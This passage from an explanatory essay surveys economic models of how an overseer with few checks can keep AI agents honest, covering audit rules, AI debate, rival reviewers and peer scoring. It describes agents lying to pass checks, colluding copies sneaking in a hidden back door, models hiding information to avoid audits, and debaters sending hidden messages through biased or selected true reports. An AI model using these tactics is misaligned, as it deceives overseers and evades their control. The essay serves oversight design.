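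If B comes after A, B's unchecked design is worth 0.5 on average. The engineer should therefore accept A's design only if it is worth more than 0.58, which leaves more than 0.5 after subtracting 0.08 for the check. The payoff is 0.588, compared with 0.608 when the engineer sees both claims together. In general, an overseer who sees candidates one at a time can get at least half of what it would get by seeing them all at once. Going last is an advantage, so the engineer should set the order and not let models choose when to submit.

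*The Dynamics of Verification when Searching for Quality* (Li and Libgober, 2026) studies a single agent that brings a new project of high or low quality each period. The overseer can accept only one and prefers to wait for a good one, while the agent wants any project accepted as soon as possible. If checking takes few enough resources and there is plenty of time, the overseer should set a deadline at which it will accept any project. Before then, it accepts only projects that the agent calls good, and checks them less and less often. If the overseer catches a lie, it never accepts any project.

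Suppose half the projects are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing, a check costs 0.6, and each day of waiting reduces the value of acceptance by 10%. The paper's formulas then give a deadline of day eight. The engineer checks 18% of claims on day one, 14.5% on day six and 10% on day seven. On day seven, an agent with a bad project can wait one day for certain acceptance, worth 0.9, so a 10% risk of losing everything is enough to deter a lie. The engineer reaches day eight without a good project less than 1% of the time.

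The pattern changes in two cases. If a check costs more than a good project is worth, the overseer should at first reject some supposedly good projects at random, and start checking only later. If time is short and a bad project is worse than none, checks may have to become more frequent as the end approaches, because the agent has less and less to lose. The second case applies to an engineer who is close to a release date and choosing among AI proposals that could do serious damage.

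Agents and tasks may also arrive at random and wait in a queue. Chen and Li (2026) find that the overseer should still use thresholds to admit agents and assign them tasks, but should adjust these thresholds as the state of the system changes.

### Copies of one model

The favoured-agent rule assumes that the candidates' values are independent. This is doubtful for two copies of one model, which are likely to do well and badly on the same tasks. In the extreme case where A and B always produce equally good designs, the engineer gains nothing by choosing between them, but still spends 0.048 on checks under the rule with a cut-off of 0.4. The payoff is 0.452, lower than the 0.5 from never checking.

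*Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Bayrak, Koçyiğit and colleagues, 2022) looks for the rule with the best worst case when the overseer knows only the range of each value and some limits on its average. A favoured-agent rule is still optimal, but its threshold depends heavily on whether the values are independent. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1 and the engineer knows only that A's average is at least 0.4 and B's is at least 0.3. If the values are independent, A is the favoured agent, and the engineer checks only if B's claim, minus the cost of a check, exceeds 0.4. If the values may be correlated in any way, the threshold rises to 1, A's highest possible value, which B can never exceed, so the engineer never checks. This is very cautious, and an engineer with records of past work could estimate how often the two models fail together instead of assuming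 the worst.

Correlated information can also help if the engineer holds it. In Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2019), *Costless Information and Costly Verification*, a single agent wants its work accepted, and the engineer has a private signal about whether to accept it, such as the result of an automated code scan. Under the best rule, the engineer accepts the work outright if the scan is good enough. Otherwise, the engineer rejects the work unless the agent appeals, and checks every appeal.

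An example adapted to code shows why the engineer may be tempted to keep the scan secret. Half of all changes are flawed, and the scan is right two times in three. The engineer wants to accept every sound change and, for illustration, half of the flawed ones.

If the agent sees the scan and the engineer accepts changes the agent admits are flawed equally often after either result, the engineer must check half of all claims that a change is sound, or one check for every four changes. If the scan is secret, the engineer can check three-quarters of the claims that contradict a bad scan and none of the others, or one check for every eight changes. The engineer can achieve the same rate without secrecy by accepting admittedly flawed changes every time after a good scan and a quarter of the time after a bad one.

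Kattwinkel and Knoepfle prove that keeping the signal secret gains nothing under the best rule if the signal matters only for what it reveals about the agent. But their model takes the signal as given. An AI that sees many scan results might learn to write flawed code that passes, which would be a reason for secrecy that the model leaves out.

Competing models may also have information about each other's work. *Simple Allocation with Correlated Types* (Niemeyer and Preusser, 2023) studies how to use such information without any checks. A rule that treats all the candidates alike can't get meaningful information out of them. With three or fewer candidates, the best approach is a jury, in which the overseer bars some candidates from winning and uses their reports to decide among the rest. Jurors can't win, so a juror that only wants to win has no reason to lie, but one that wants a copy of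 itself to win does.

Copies that share an aim can defeat the favoured-agent rule too. Suppose both models aim to get a hidden back door installed, and A's design contains it. If B always claims less than 0.4, the engineer will adopt A's design without checking it. Neither model could gain by lying alone, but the rule doesn't stop them from acting together.

The engineer can block this by making "adopt nothing" the default, as in the second step of the construction above. Every design then has to pass a check before the engineer uses it. When the models are honest, this lowers the payoff per decision from 0.608 to 0.587. Two models that coordinate can still stop the engineer from adopting good designs by understating their value, but they can't get a bad design adopted unless the check misses it.

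## How should a fixed number of checks be spread over many claims?

An agent's own claims can help an overseer with a fixed number of checks decide what to check. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a small version of this problem. A speaker wants a listener to accept a request, whatever the facts are. Two facts determine whether the listener should accept, but the listener can check only one. For example, a job applicant describes two previous jobs, and the employer can interview only one of the former bosses.

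### One check for two facts

Suppose the coding agent submits a change with a speed score and a security score. The scores are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The engineer wants to accept the change if the scores add up to at least 1, which happens half the time. The agent knows both scores and always wants acceptance. The engineer can measure only one score and can punish a lie only by rejecting the change.

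| Engineer's rule | Share of wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Accept everything, or reject everything | 1/2 |
| Measure speed and accept if it is at least 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Ask for both scores, measure one at random, and accept if it matches the claim | 1/4 |
| Let the agent choose which score to measure, and accept if it is at least 2/3 | 1/6 |

The random check in the third row never rejects a good change. But an agent with a bad change can get it accepted half the time by reporting one score truthfully and exaggerating the other.

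Under the last rule, the engineer makes three kinds of mistake, each with probability 1/18. The engineer rejects good changes with two middling scores, such as 0.6 and 0.6, and accepts some bad changes that are fast but insecure and some that are secure but slow.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every rule is wrong at least 1/6 of the time. Suppose a good change scores 0.6 on both speed and security, one bad change scores 0.6 on speed and 0.2 on security, and another bad change scores 0.2 on speed and 0.6 on security. If the engineer accepts the good change after measuring its speed, the agent could make the same claims about the bad change with a speed of 0.6, and the engineer would accept that too. If the engineer measures security instead, the other bad change gets through. The error probabilities for the three changes therefore add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein get the 1/6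 bound by fitting enough of these triples, without overlap, into the square of possible scores.

With two facts, they also show that the listener can keep the error rate at or below 1/3, whatever makes a request acceptable, and never needs more randomness than a coin toss. With three facts, randomness can help even when the criterion is simple. Suppose a change must meet at least two of three requirements, and each is met half the time. The engineer can ask the agent to name two requirements the change meets, then check one of them at random. This rule is wrong in 3/16 of cases, compared with 1/4 for the best rule without randomness.

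The problem is hard partly because acceptance is all or nothing. *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) lets the sender's payoff depend more generally on what the receiver believes. Carroll and Egorov find that a receiver who can check only one fact can often learn all the facts by choosing at random which one to check.

For example, suppose the agent's credit is the sum of its two scores. The engineer measures one score, chosen with probability proportional to its claimed value. If the measurement matches the claim, the agent gets credit for both claimed scores. If it doesn't, the agent gets credit only for the measured score. An agent with scores of 0.3 and 0.4 earns 0.7 by being honest. If it claims 0.8 and 0.4, the engineer measures the exaggerated score with probability 2/3, and the agent earns (2/3)·0.3 + (1/3)·1.2 = 0.6 on average. No other false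 claim earns more than honesty on average.

Carroll and Egorov can construct such a rule whenever the payoff is *submodular*, meaning that a better score on one fact adds no more when the other score is high than when it is low. The receiver can't learn everything if the payoff is strictly supermodular, as when code is worth something only if it is both fast and secure. An agent with one good score will then claim to have two, and a receiver with a single check cannot always check the bad one.

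### A cap on checks is different from a price

In many of the models in earlier sections, each check has a cost. The engineer with 100 claims instead faces a cap, with time for only ten checks that day. Without the cap, the engineer could promise to check one in eight claims of success, however many arrived. The cap rules out that promise, because one in eight could come to more than ten checks.

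Suppose each of the 100 tasks belongs to a different agent, 20 of the tasks are untested, and the penalty F is 8. An agent then has no reason to lie if the probability of a check is at least 1/9, or 11.1%. If all 20 agents admit that their work is untested, the probability is 12.5%, as in the earlier example, and each of them does better by being honest. If all 20 lie, the ten checks are spread over 100 claims, the probability falls to 10%, and each agent does better by lying. Both situations are equilibria, because each lie makes the others less likely to be checked. If the engineer could run two more checks whenever all 100 agents claim to have tested their work, the probability would rise to 12% and the dishonest equilibrium would disappear.

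Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, work out the best rule for an overseer who hands out a resource such as carbon permits or computing time. Every agent wants as much as possible, while the overseer wants to give each agent exactly what it needs. The overseer can check up to k of the n agents at no cost.

Under the best rule, an agent that claims less than a cutoff gets the cutoff amount, and the overseer never checks its claim. The overseer may check higher claims. The agent gets its full claim if a check confirms it and nothing if a check exposes a lie. Without a check, it usually gets less than it claimed. The table uses the paper's example of two agents and one check, with needs equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and a particular formula for the overseer's losses.

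| Claimed need | Probability of a check | Amount if a check confirms the claim | Amount without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | – | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 1.0 | 82% | 1.00 | 0.89 |

An agent earns the same on average whichever lie it tells. If it falsely claims 1.0, it gets 0.89 when it isn't checked, which happens 18% of the time, so it averages 0.16. An agent that falsely claims 0.5 also averages 0.16. If one lie earned less than the others, the overseer could check that claim less often and use the saved checks on other claims.

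Because of the cap, whether the overseer checks one agent can depend on what the other claims. In this example, the overseer checks an agent that claims between 0.20 and 0.36 only if the other agent claims less. If each check had a price instead of there being a cap, the overseer could treat each agent separately.

Brzustowski and Erlanson show that this difference disappears in large groups. An overseer with 50 checks for 100 agents can follow rules that an overseer with one check for two agents can't, because the share of agents making high claims varies less from day to day. In the limit, the cap has the same effect as a price per check at which the overseer would choose to buy exactly that many. An engineer in charge of several small teams of agents should therefore pool the checks instead of giving each team its own. But this result assumes that the other agents are honest, so it doesn't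 rule out the dishonest equilibrium among the 100 agents above.

A cap on checks also changes who gets one of several identical prizes. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2024) studies an overseer with more prizes than checks, such as an engineer who can give five agents access to a server but can verify only two. The best rule has two cutoffs. An agent gets access if its value is above the higher cutoff and among the top five, or above the lower cutoff and among the top two. The engineer allocates any remaining places by lottery.

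### Making every lie equally unattractive

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* applies the same principle of equal lies to agents that report one of several levels. Suppose the coding agents describe their work as "drafted", "working" or "tested", and earn 1, 2 or 3 points for it. If a check exposes an exaggeration, the agent loses 5 points from its total, so a caught liar that claimed "tested" ends up with −2. A false claim then earns, on average,

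credit for the claim − 5 × probability of a check

This does not depend on the agent's true level. To keep everyone honest, the engineer must ensure that no lie earns more than 1 point, which is what an agent with drafted work gets by telling the truth. A false "working" claim earns 2 − 5p, so p must be at least 0.2. A false "tested" claim earns 3 − 5p, so p must be at least 0.4. Claims of "drafted" need no checks.

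In general, if the engineer wants the best lie to earn u, the probability of checking a claim should be

(credit for the claim − u)/penalty

for every claim that pays more than u, and zero for the rest. The choice of u divides the agents into two groups. Those whose true level pays more than u are honest, and those whose true level pays less all lie. The table shows three choices for a day with 50 drafted, 30 working and 20 tested tasks.

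| Probability of checking "working" | Probability of checking "tested" | Who lies | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Nobody | 14 |
| 0 | 0.2 | Agents with drafted work, who claim "working" | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | Everyone below "tested", who all claim "tested" | 0 |

(At exactly these probabilities some agents are indifferent between honesty and a lie, so the engineer should check slightly more often.)

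Using the reports to direct the checks lets the engineer make everyone honest with 14 checks, instead of the 40 needed if every claim were checked with the same probability. With only four checks, as in the middle row, the engineer can no longer tell drafted work from working code but can still trust a claim of "tested". Which row is best depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm each kind of lie does. In one simulation in the paper, when most agents are at the top level, the overseer does best to let everyone claim that level.

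Ten checks are too few for full honesty here, but the engineer can use them to minimize the most an agent can gain by lying. Four checks on the 20 claims of "tested" cut the value of a false one from 3 to 2, the same as a false claim of "working". The engineer then spreads the other six evenly over all 50 claims above "drafted", which cuts the value of either lie to 1.4. An agent with drafted work can then gain at most 0.4 points by lying, compared with 1.5 if the engineer had spread the ten checks evenly over all 100 claims. That may be enough for agents with some preference for honesty, but agents that pursue every gain will still lie.

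Security agencies face a similar problem when they have more places to protect than patrols. They can model it as a *Stackelberg security game*, in which a defender commits to a random schedule and an attacker who knows the probabilities picks the best target. Los Angeles International Airport and the US Coast Guard have planned patrols this way. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the same methods to assign scarce reviewers to AI systems in areas such as coding, medicine and law. In this proposal, the "attacker" is a malicious person or the worst possible failure, and not necessarily the AI itself. Kim and colleagues report no experiments, and they acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how much harm each kind of failure would do.

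### Guarding against the worst equilibrium

Economists often look for a rule under which honesty is an equilibrium and assume agents will play that equilibrium. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* instead judges each rule by its worst equilibrium.

This changes the advice even when the number of checks is unlimited. In one of the paper's examples, half the agents have a low type and half a high one, and a low type is indifferent between honesty and lying when the overseer checks exactly 25% of high claims. The overseer's payoff is then 1.875 if the agents are honest but 0.25 if they lie. If the overseer checks 26% of high claims instead, honesty is the only equilibrium and the payoff is 1.87. An overseer should therefore check slightly more often than the deterrence condition requires, since the extra checks reduce its payoff very little.

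Under a cap, the engineer needs a larger margin. Suppose they have exactly the 14 checks that full honesty requires. If all 100 agents claim "tested", each faces a check with a probability of only 0.14, so a false claim earns 3 − 0.7 = 2.3 points. That is more than an agent with drafted or working code can get by being honest, so they all keep lying. The paper proves that this equilibrium exists under every rule that uses at most

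number of claims × (top credit − second-highest credit)/penalty

checks, which is 100 × (3 − 2)/5 = 20 in this example.

With 21 checks, the engineer can eliminate it by announcing a rule that depends on the mix of reports:

- If the reports match the expected mix of 50, 30 and 20, use 14 checks as in the first row of the table.
- If too many agents claim "tested", use all 21 checks on those claims.
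- If the mix is wrong in any other way, check nobody.

If all the agents claim "tested", a false claim now earns 1.95, so agents with working code would rather be honest. The last part of the rule makes other dishonest patterns unstable. For example, if every agent with drafted work claims "working", the engineer checks nobody, and those agents would do even better by claiming "tested". The only stable pattern is the honest one, in which the engineer uses 14 checks and keeps seven in reserve.

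This guarantee rests on the strong assumptions that the engineer knows the true mix of work in advance and that there are so many agents that no single report changes the mix noticeably. The paper leaves open the case of a finite number of agents. The proof also covers only equilibria, so it doesn't show that models that adjust gradually during training will ever reach the honest equilibrium. Until they do, the engineer may have promised to check nobody while many of them are lying.

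An engineer who pays per check doesn't need such a rule, because they can announce fixed checking probabilities and buy more checks if more agents make high claims. In that case, the paper finds no benefit from waiting to see the mix of reports, as long as moving to a higher claim never raises the penalty by a larger percentage than the credit.

### When an AI can avoid checks by saying less

Under all these rules, an agent's report affects how likely the agent is to be checked. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which this gives the AI a reason to hide information.

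A language model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. The parts might be the paragraphs of a text, the numbers in a mathematics problem, or details about a person. A part's true influence is the probability that changing it alters the answer. To check a rating, the overseer changes that part three times and measures how often the answer changes. The model's penalty is the square of the difference between its rating and this measured frequency.

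Each check requires several more runs of the model, so the overseer can't check every part. It seems natural to concentrate on the parts that the model calls important. Zhang and colleagues show why this goes wrong by splitting the average penalty from a check into two terms:

(rating − influence)² + influence × (1 − influence)/3

The first term is the model's own error, which is zero if the model is honest. The second is noise from using only three trials. If a part changes the answer half the time, the honest rating is 0.5, but three trials can only give 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. An honest model therefore loses 0.083 on average whenever the overseer checks that part.

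If the overseer decides which parts to check without looking at the ratings, the model can't avoid the noise, so it does best by being honest. But if the probability of a check is proportional to the rating, a part rated zero is never checked. If the input has two parts, each with an influence of 0.5, and the overseer makes one check, an honest model loses 0.083 on average, while one that rates both parts zero loses nothing.

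Rewarding the model for reporting influence creates the opposite problem, because the model can also gain by reporting influence that doesn't exist. Zhang and colleagues consider a bonus B for each part that the model rates above zero and the overseer then checks, even if the part turns out to have no influence. When the overseer checks an irrelevant part rated r, the penalty is only r², so the model gains from any rating above zero and below the square root of B. With the bonus they used, the model's best rating for an irrelevant part was about 0.39.

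They fix this by reserving a share of the checks, which they call a floor, and assigning it without regard to the ratings. The remaining checks can still follow the ratings. In the example with two parts, a model that rates both at zero now loses 0.25 + 0.083 = 0.333 whenever one of the reserved checks happens. The model does better by rating honestly if the reserved share is above 25%, because at 25% the expected loss from rating both at zero is 0.25 × 0.333 = 0.083.

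The share needed depends on how strong the influences are. It is 3.6% if both parts change the answer nine times in ten, but 75% if they change it one time in ten, because the model's error from rating such weak influences at zero is small compared with the noise it avoids. A small floor therefore does much more to reveal strong influences than weak ones. The formula compares honesty only with complete silence, but Zhang and colleagues also simulated partial distortions and found that honesty did better than all of them when the floor was at least 10%.

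To test the theory, they measured influences for 200 questions from each of four benchmarks, using five commercial models from Qwen and DeepSeek. They then computed what a perfectly rational agent would report in each of the resulting 4,000 cases.

| How the overseer chooses checks | Parts the agent hides | Parts it exaggerates | Parts it rates truthfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the ratings | 36.9% | 0% | 63.1% |
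| The same, with a bonus | 0.4% | 63.1% | 36.5% |
| Without regard to the ratings | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With a 10% floor, about 98% of ratings were truthful. Two other standard scoring rules gave similar results, so the problem comes from how the checks are chosen, not from squaring the errors.

The first row may understate the problem. In the first row, the agent rated 63.1% of parts truthfully, and with the bonus, it exaggerated exactly the same share. Since the bonus encourages the agent to exaggerate irrelevant parts, the truthful ratings in the first row were probably zeros for parts that had no influence. If so, the agent hid essentially every part that mattered.

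These figures describe an ideal agent. Zhang and colleagues also gave the five real models a menu of possible reports, including an honest one and one that rated everything at zero. When the menu listed the expected reward for each report, the models almost always chose the all-zero report if checks followed the ratings and the honest one if they did not. But the prompt told them to pick the option with the highest reward shown, so this mostly shows that they can compare the listed rewards. When the prompt only described the checking rule and the models had to work out the best report themselves, they chose the honest one much less often under the rule that rewards honesty.

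In a repeated game with feedback on their scores, the models hid more when checks were allocated according to the ratings. The pattern was clearer for the two strongest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, over 20 rounds. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence only of the effect's direction.

None of the experiments trained a model on these scores. Training could have a stronger effect, since it doesn't require the model to work out the incentive.

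### When can reports safely direct the checks?

Using the agents' reports to decide what to check reduced the number of checks needed from 40 to 14 in one example, but led an AI to hide what mattered in another. These results don't conflict, because a check affects an honest agent differently in the two cases.

In the example with three levels, checks are exact, so an honest agent that claims "tested" loses nothing when the engineer checks it. In other models, an honest agent gains from a check. Brzustowski and Erlanson's agents get their full claim only after a check confirms it, and Border and Sobel's taxpayers often get a refund. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, also finds that an overseer with full commitment should reward agents that random inspections show to be truthful. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* requires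 that a truthful agent is never penalized.

In Zhang and colleagues' setting, an honest model usually loses from a check and gets nothing in return for a high rating. Their hiring example shows how much depends on the noise. Each part of the input either always changes the answer or never does, so repeated trials always agree, the noise term is zero, and an honest report scores exactly as well as silence. They describe a rational agent as hiding everything in this case, but by their formula it is indifferent between reporting and hiding. Some of the hidden parts in their simulation may be ties of this kind, which even a very small floor would break in favour of honesty.

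The same problem could easily arise for the engineer. Suppose they ask the agent to flag any change that affects the payment system, then check every flagged change and 5% of the others. If one sound change in ten wrongly fails its check and the penalty is 9 points, an honest agent loses 0.9 points on average each time it flags a sound change. Because only 5% of unflagged changes are checked, the agent loses only about 0.5 points on average by leaving the flag out, even if the engineer also deducts 9 points for every missing flag that a check finds. The agent therefore does better by not flagging anything.

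The engineer could fix this in three ways. They could check at least 9.1% of unflagged changes, so that omitting a flag loses the agent at least as many points on average as flagging honestly. They could also take a second look at each change that fails a check before imposing a penalty. If that reduces false alarms from one in ten to one in a hundred, flagging a sound change loses the agent only 0.09 points on average, and checking the original 5% of unflagged changes is enough. Or they could reward the agent for each flag that a check confirms as correct. Unlike the bonus that Zhang and colleagues tested, this reward gives the agent no reason to flag irrelevant changes, as long as the check correctly identifies which changes affect payments.

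For the ratings, the overseer can offset the noise by crediting the model with D × (1 − D)/(n − 1) after the check, where D is the share of the n trials that changed the answer. For example, if one of three trials changes the answer, the credit is 0.11. The credit equals the noise term on average, so an honest model loses nothing on average from a check. The model can't influence the credit through its ratings. As long as every part has some chance of being checked, honest ratings are the unique best report, whether the influences are strong or weak.

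A small floor or a refund is enough when the AI hides information only to avoid noisy checks, but it may have stronger reasons. If the engineer reserves one of the ten daily checks for a claim drawn at random from all 100, each claim has at least a 1% chance of being checked. With F = 9, that deters only lies worth up to 0.09 points. If an agent has put a back door into the login system and described the change as routine, the engineer has a 1% chance of finding it unless something other than the agent's report, such as a second AI, prompts a check of that change.

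## Can a rival AI show the overseer where to look?

Suppose one of 1,000 claims is false. Ten random checks will find it 1% of the time. If a second AI knows which claim is false and names it, the engineer needs only one check. The engineer doesn't have to trust this rival, because the check will show whether the accusation is right. But this works only if the rival can find the false claim, gains by exposing it, and doesn't collude with the agent.

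A rival AI that finds most flaws is especially useful against large lies. If it finds 90% of false claims, it deters lying as much as randomly checking 90% of all claims would.

The engineer can encourage the rival to speak by rewarding each accusation that a check confirms. But if there is no penalty for false accusations, the rival will accuse every claim, which won't help the engineer choose what to check. A check is worth the engineer's time only when the chance of a false claim is above 10%. If the rival earns 9 points for a correct accusation and loses 1 for a wrong one, it gains on average from accusing a claim exactly when that chance is above 10%.

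Collusion is harder to deal with. A rival that shares the agent's hidden aim will stay silent, and the engineer can't tell its silence from that of a rival that found nothing. A copy of the agent is therefore a poor choice of rival.

### Believing a claim unless the rival refutes it

In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) study a decision maker who hears from several informed parties, each with its own interests and a limited ability to prove what it says. They ask when the decision maker can reach the right conclusion while knowing very little about the parties' preferences or strategies. Surprisingly little proof is enough if the decision maker knows that the parties' interests conflict. For example, the decision maker can believe one party unless another refutes it.

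*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) gives an example where one proof settles the matter. Adapted to code, the example has five test reports, each favouring either shipping a change or holding it back. The engineer wants to follow the majority but has time to read only one report. Model A's goal is to get the change shipped, model B's is to get it held back, and both have access to all five reports.

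The engineer asks A to name three reports that favour shipping, then lets B choose one of the three for the engineer to read. If at least three reports favour shipping, A can name them, and whichever one B chooses will favour shipping. If fewer than three do, any list A gives must include a report against shipping, and B will choose that one. Either way, the engineer makes the right decision. Without B, an engineer who read one of the three at random would miss a single false entry two times in three. The rule also works for 1,001 reports, where A names 501 and the engineer still reads only one.

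A rival also helps with the change whose speed and security scores had to add up to at least 1. With one measurement and no rival, every rule was wrong at least one time in six. Suppose instead that the agent claims both scores, and a rival that wants the change rejected chooses which one to measure. If the claimed scores add up to at least 1 but the true scores don't, the agent must have exaggerated at least one of them. The rival chooses an exaggerated score, so the engineer makes no mistakes.

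### Why the order of speaking matters

The main model in *Debates and Decisions* is more restrictive. Each debater can present only genuine reports that support its own side, and the listener can take in two reports in total. If each of the five reports is equally likely to favour either side, there are 32 equally likely combinations.

| Rule | Combinations the engineer gets wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
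| A must show any two reports that favour shipping | 10 | 31% |
| A must show two from the same group, either reports 1–3 or reports 4–5 | 4 | 13% |
| A and B each show one report at the same time (best rule) | 5 | 16% |
| A shows one report, then B replies with one (best rule) | 3 | 9% |

The grouping in the second row works because any three reports must include at least two from the same group. A can therefore always win when it should, and it wins wrongly only when exactly two reports favour shipping and both are in the same group.

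The best rule overall needs a rival that speaks second. The table shows which replies win for B. After any other reply, the engineer ships the change.

| A shows | B wins by replying with |
|---|---|
| Report 1 | Report 2 |
| Report 2 | Report 3 or 5 |
| Report 3 | Report 4 |
| Report 4 | Report 2 or 5 |
| Report 5 | Report 1 or 4 |

If A shows report 1 and B replies with report 3, B loses, even though the two reports carry equal weight. B would have shown report 2 if that report had helped its case, so the engineer can infer that report 2 also favours shipping. The engineer learns about three reports by reading two. B must know which report it is answering, so the engineer can't make this inference when A and B speak at the same time.

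Glazer and Rubinstein suspect that people already reason this way. They asked 58 students to imagine a debate about which of two television channels is better. The opponent has cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes, and the student can reply with a favourable report on either Wednesday or Thursday. About 69% thought Wednesday was the stronger reply, although the two days are equally informative. A listener who heard the Thursday report might wonder why the speaker had skipped Wednesday.

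The advantage of a second speaker depends on a fairly intricate rule, and a badly designed debate can be worse than having no rival. Suppose reports 1–3 are about speed and reports 4–5 are about security, and the engineer simply requires B to answer A's report with one from the same group. The engineer is then wrong in seven combinations, compared with four when A alone must show two reports from the same group.

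### Spending one check on the disputed step

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *AI debate* in 2018. Two AIs break a hard question into smaller ones until they disagree about something that a much weaker judge can settle. An overseer who can make only a few checks can use that disagreement to decide what to check. If A presents a calculation with 1,000 steps, B names a step it considers wrong and the engineer checks only that step. If B accepts every step, the engineer accepts the result.

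*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a version of debate in which steps can involve chance or human judgment. At each step, A reports the probability of a particular outcome, and B either accepts the report or stops the debate. If B stops it, the judge samples the disputed step many times and rules on whether A's report was accurate enough.

The number of samples doesn't grow with the length of the calculation, so the method could work for calculations far too long for the judge to repeat. But with the constants in the protocol, a single check takes more than ten million samples. This is probably more than necessary, because the constants that make a proof work are often much larger than practice requires.

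### When the judge cannot check the dispute

Some disagreements never reduce to a step that the judge can verify. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds. The judges could ask questions but not open the sources. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one side, which was wrong about half the time.

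The 68 judges in the consultancy condition were split evenly between people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and sceptics. Each condition had 448 sessions.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Consultancy did the most damage when the adviser argued for the wrong answer and the judge had started with the right one. Only 49% of these judges kept the right answer. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancy sessions, compared with 9% of debates. Among sceptics, the difference in final accuracy between consultancy and debate was not statistically significant.

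The gap between debate and consultancy may partly reflect differences between the judges. Rahman and colleagues chose 51 of the 68 consultancy judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges had also already practised the task during consultancy. They were about as accurate before the debates as the full group had been before consultancy, so they probably didn't know much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

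The experiment doesn't show what quotations added, because debaters and advisers could both quote sources and highlight passages as "verified" evidence. These quotations were also much weaker than hard evidence. The study also tested AI judges, and some were told that a passage counted as verified if it came with a link. The sources included misinformation that supported the false side, and GPT-4o had expanded the search excerpts.

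If the judges' errors fall equally on true and false claims, a judge's verdict after a debate works like a check with d = 0.7 and a = 0.3. With F = 9, the engineer would have to have 23% of claims debated to deter a lie worth 1 point, compared with 42% for consultancy. Even debating every claim would deter only lies worth up to 12 points. A rival is far more useful when a check can settle its objections.

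### Steering without a false report

An AI can use a debate to advance a second aim even when the debate ends in the right verdict. Holland and colleagues give the example of an AI that has to show that a bridge is unsafe and also aims to make its audience blame neglected maintenance. It can prove its case with evidence that points to maintenance failures. Its opponent gains nothing by objecting, because the bridge really is unsafe.

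A choice among true reports can also carry a hidden message. If an agent has found eight real bugs and the engineer asks for one, its choice can convey three bits to anyone who knows what each bug stands for. Checking the reported bug won't reveal the message, because any of the eight would pass.

In the formal model, the judge tolerates small errors because it can only estimate each probability from samples. A takes advantage of this by shifting its reports slightly in one direction, which it can do without losing. Suppose every step is a fair coin toss, and A reports either 51% or 49% throughout, depending on the message it wants to send. The debate draws each outcome using A's reported probability. Someone who counts the outcomes can guess the message correctly about 58% of the time after 100 steps and about 98% of the time after 10,000.

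Holland and colleagues prove that small enough shifts barely change A's chance of winning, while the information they reveal grows with the number of steps and the square of the shift. Their paper has no experiments, so it shows that such steering is possible in principle but not that current models do it.

As a partial remedy, they also let B object when A's errors over a window of recent steps lean in one direction. A window four times as long can reveal a shift half as large. An honest A still wins at least 60% of the time when its claim is true, while an A that shifts its reports by more than the detectable amount wins less than 1% of the time. But the judge now has to examine every step in the window, so debate saves the judge less work.

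The remedy also catches only a steady shift. A could raise its reports on odd-numbered steps and lower them on even-numbered ones to send one message, and do the reverse to send the other. Its errors would average to zero over the window, but the pattern would carry as much information as a steady shift.

### Letting AIs score one another

Bergemann and colleagues describe a way for AIs to discipline one another without any checks. In a version of their example, two AIs review a code change that is sound half the time. If it is sound, neither sees a flaw. If it is flawed, exactly one reviewer, at random, sees the flaw. The engineer wants to ship the change only if it is sound, but both reviewers want it to ship regardless.

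If a reviewer saw nothing, there is a two-thirds chance that the other saw nothing either, but if it saw the flaw, the other certainly didn't. The engineer can therefore treat each report as a prediction of the other and score its accuracy.

| Reviewer's report | Score if the other reports "clean" | Score if the other reports "flaw" |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| "Flaw" | 1 | −1 |

If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer that saw the flaw scores 1 by reporting it and 7/9 by hiding it. A reviewer that saw nothing averages 5/9 by saying so and 1/3 by inventing a flaw. Honesty scores 2/9 more in both cases. The engineer also deducts whatever a reviewer gains from shipping, and can multiply the scores if the temptation to lie is larger.

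The engineer must know what each type of reviewer believes about the other, and different types must hold different beliefs. The method also assumes that rewards can be as large as necessary at no cost. Even then, honesty is only one equilibrium. If one reviewer always reports "clean" and the other always reports "flaw", neither gains by changing its report alone. Two reviewers that collude by always reporting "clean" score 7/9 each, more than the average of 2/3 for honest reviewers.

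There is some evidence that the approach can work in practice. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments by Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) in which a language model lost accuracy when it was trained to deceive, then regained most of it when trained on answers ranked by peer scores.

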